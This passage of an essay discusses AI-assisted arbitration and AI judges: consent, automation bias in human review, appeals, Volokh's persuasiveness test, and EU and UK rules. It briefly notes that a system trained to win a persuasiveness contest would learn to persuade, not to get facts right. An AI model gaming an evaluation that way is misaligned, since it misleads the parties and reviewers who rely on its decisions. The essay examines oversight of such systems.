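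The usual defence of finality in arbitration is that the process would be pointless if the loser could start again in court. Finality is easier to defend here than in criminal law, because the parties chose a quick decision and nobody goes to prison. But it also makes the checks before the arbitrator signs the award more important than they would be in a court whose findings are open to appeal.

### What consent can justify

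Consent can justify accepting more mistakes, and a truth-first thinker can agree. Suppose ordinary arbitration costs each side $15,000 and reaches the right result 95% of the time, while the AI service costs each side $9,000 and is right 90% of the time. (The accuracy figures are invented.) If the contractor really owes Lena the $60,000 and she has an average chance of proving it, her expected gain is

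- 0.95 × $60,000 − $15,000 = $42,000 in ordinary arbitration, and
- 0.90 × $60,000 − $9,000 = $45,000 with the AI service.

A contractor who owed nothing would also be $3,000 better off with the AI service, losing $15,000 on average instead of $18,000. An honest party on either side therefore has good reason to choose the less accurate process. The advantage disappears when the claim reaches $120,000, because the five-percentage-point loss in accuracy then costs $6,000, as much as the service saves. For a larger claim, either party would do better to pay for the more accurate process.

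This reasoning assumes that the parties know roughly how accurate each process is, but nobody can yet tell them how accurate the AI service is. It also assumes that they choose freely. The AAA's current rules protect that choice, since the other side can refuse after the dispute has begun, when it knows what is at stake. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect companies to start writing AI arbitration into their contracts before any dispute arises. That is fine between two large builders, but in a phone contract or a job offer, the weaker party usually has to accept the clause or go without the phone or the job.

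American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses of that kind. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, the Supreme Court upheld a clause in a mobile phone contract that barred customers from bringing claims as a group. A 2013 EU directive is better for consumers. Under it, an agreement made before a dispute arose does not bind them if it would deprive them of their right to go to court. A similar rule for AI would let a customer choose a fast automated decision about a broken washing machine, but the seller could not bind her to one in advance.

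In criminal cases consent justifies much less. A conviction is a public statement that someone committed a crime, and it affects victims and, if the wrong person is convicted, anyone the real offender harms next. None of them consented. The defendant's own consent may also carry little weight. If prosecutors offered shorter sentences to people who accepted trial by AI, many innocent defendants would accept for the same reasons that Josephine Hamilton pleaded guilty. Joseph Kennedy suggests that the fair comparison may be with no trial at all. This is a serious argument for reforming plea bargaining, but defendants who accepted trial by AI to get a shorter sentence would still be choosing under pressure.

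### If the parties had the last word

The system might draft an award in Lena's favour because it infers from the photographs that the contractor must have known about the extra work. The human arbitrator might then rewrite the draft to reject her claim. At present, the version the arbitrator signs counts as the award. The parties, an appeal court or the system itself could have the last word instead.

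The parties often know more about what happened than anyone who decides their case. A site manager, for example, knows whether he sent a disputed message. The money is also theirs, so nobody is wronged if two businesses think an award is mistaken and settle on different terms. The AAA's rules let parties pause the case to negotiate or agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

But a settlement depends on bargaining power as well as the facts. If Lena has to pay her crew on Friday, she may accept $20,000 to settle a $60,000 debt. If the parties can't agree, somebody else has to decide.

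### The human who signs

A human arbitrator can notice issues that past awards did not prepare the AI system for, and the parties know whose decision it is. The arbitrator must disclose conflicts of interest and can be removed for bias. Critics doubt that the decision will really be the arbitrator's. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators may merely approve a machine's reasoning after the fact. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece from May 2026, answers that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. Perhaps they will, but the work will stop feeling like an experiment after hundreds of cases, and their vigilance may fade.

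Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, raised the same worry about courts in November 2026. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, he said people tend to accept a machine's answer because it is usually right, so the human reviewer may gradually come to approve its answers without scrutiny.

Experience with other systems partly supports this. Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure alone proves little, since staff should rarely change the results of an accurate program. Experiments with deliberate mistakes are more informative. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions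 they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Reviewers do better when they have information the machine lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records. An arbitrator is in a similar position only if they have read the submissions rather than just the summaries. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the AAA had published no firm guidance on how thorough the arbitrator's review must be.

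Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose 10 of 100 AI drafts are wrong. If the arbitrator corrects five of them but wrongly rewrites five of the 90 correct ones, 10 awards are still wrong. If the AI improves until only two drafts in 100 are wrong, and the arbitrator corrects one but still wrongly rewrites five correct ones, the review raises the number of wrong awards from two to six. As AI improves, the argument that human review makes awards more accurate gets weaker, but this doesn't affect the procedure-first argument that people are entitled to a decision by someone who can answer for it.

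Human decision-makers themselves have limited accountability. Under the AAA's rules, the parties cannot sue the arbitrator. Judges have similar protection. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (August 2026), a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that the judge had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. A federal court dismissed the claim because judges are immune from suits for damages over normal judicial functions, which include issuing rulings. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, stresses in Reason that the court did not decide whether the allegation was true. The court did not approve of the practice either, and a litigant can still raise the matter on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

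The AAA could make the review more than a formality by asking arbitrators to write down their view of each issue before they open the draft. That would reduce the savings, so the AAA might do this in one case in ten, chosen at random, and publish how often the arbitrators' views differed from the draft. The arbitrators would also need to stay competent. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports Lord Sales's concern that judges who stop researching and writing for themselves will lose the ability to check a machine that does this work for them. He proposes training some lawyers without AI. The radiologists' results support him, since the experienced ones were better at resisting bad suggestions.

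### Review by a court

An appeal court is independent of whoever built and sold the system, it gives its reasons in public, and one of its rulings can correct a mistake in many later cases. Lord Sales suggested that AI might make the first decision in areas such as welfare or planning, and a human court could review it. He noted that the European Court of Human Rights already accepts decisions by specialist officials when a court supervises them adequately.

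Courts can correct only the errors that people bring to them. If an AI system decides 1,000 small claims, gets 100 wrong, and a fifth of the people it wronged appeal, then even a court that makes no mistakes leaves 80 errors uncorrected. Michigan's fraud findings show that appeals don't help people who never learn they were accused.

In arbitration, the court's role is narrower still. Lawyers expect the losing party to argue that the human arbitrator handed the decision to the AI. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* notes the risk of a claim that the arbitrator exceeded their powers by using AI, and says the parties' agreement to the process reduces that risk. Bates and Torres-Fowler think such challenges will raise, among other issues, whether the human exercised independent judgment. Whether the human did so will be very hard to prove. The parties do not see the draft, the AAA decides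 which stored documents are confidential, and parties who use the rules promise not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify. The judge may have only the arbitrator's signature as evidence.

Giving the parties the AI's draft together with the final award would solve much of this. The AAA could object that losing parties would seize on every change, and that human judges don't publish their drafts. But a judge's draft is a stage in one person's thinking, whereas the parties agreed to have the AI make a preliminary decision, so they have a stronger claim to know what it decided.

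### Letting the system decide

Volokh made the best-known case for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes a test in which AI and human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions are at least as persuasive as an average judge's, and the system is secure against hacking, he would in principle accept it as a judge. It doesn't matter to him whether the AI understands anything, because we can't see inside human judges' minds either and rely on what they write.

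His argument is hard to answer on questions of law, where there is little besides the reasons to judge an opinion by. It is much weaker on questions of fact. The panel reads the opinion and perhaps the file, but neither contains the text message on the foreman's phone. An award rejecting Lena's claim or an opinion upholding Seema Misra's conviction could be well reasoned and still get the facts wrong. To test fact-finding, the panel would need cases with a known answer, such as staged thefts. Even on law, a persuasive opinion can be wrong, and a system trained for this contest would learn to persuade.

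Accuracy alone is not enough to justify giving an AI system the last word. If no one could review its decisions, the system would have no way to detect that its record was false, and the company that maintains it could change its decisions with an update. The other institutions have sometimes corrected each other, as when Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions or when governors have granted clemency to prisoners whom the courts had denied relief.

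### A right to a human judge

Some people would refuse an AI judge even if it made fewer mistakes. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be subject to judgment. Jurors who send a man to prison know that they could one day be tried themselves, which a machine could not be. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, also regards judging as fundamentally human, according to *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* in Scottish Legal News.

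Aziz Huq answers in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better, since human judges are also biased and hard to understand. For small sums of money, he seems to be right. Most people would rather get back $500 they are owed than lose it because of a ruling by someone who understands how they feel. The argument about changing places is stronger when the state punishes someone, because a criminal verdict expresses blame and it matters who assigns it. The argument is weak in Lena's case because the arbitrator is unlikely to face a claim over a roof.

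A right to a human judge would also do little for a defendant if a judge's signature on the AI's decision were enough to satisfy it. A more useful right would be to a decision by a person who has read the evidence and formed a view of it. Two companies could waive that right, but the state should not be able to offer a defendant a shorter sentence for waiving it.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal". According to Solicitor News, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said it remains unclear whether machine-led decisions could meet that requirement. Lord Sales pointed out that people can already waive their Article 6 rights if they do so voluntarily and with proper information.

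### What the rules now require

The EU's AI Act allows AI in courts but classes as high-risk any system meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It treats similar uses in arbitration the same way when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Companies that supply such systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and the Act mentions the danger of over-reliance. Its preamble adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

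UNESCO published non-binding guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. Their 15 principles include human oversight and the ability to contest a decision.

TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026) reports that the judiciary of England and Wales confirmed on 9 October 2026 that judges may use approved AI tools but AI may not decide any case. A similar limit applies to adjudication, a fast procedure that UK law gives builders for private construction disputes. Brodies' *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) explains that the government's default scheme for adjudication and a widely used family of standard contracts both require the adjudicator to be a natural person. An arrangement like the AAA's might satisfy that wording, because a person signs the decision.

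Six weeks after the judiciary's statement, Lord Sales suggested that courts might experiment with automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially if both parties agree. His reason was that AI already helps people write and file so many claims that courts may need AI to deal with them. He called serious criminal proceedings "a very different matter". His proposal would require a change to the October policy. It would also put a burden on whoever designs the consent form, because a person with a £300 claim who must choose between a machine's decision this week and a judge's next year may agree without thinking much about their Article 6 right to a fair hearing.
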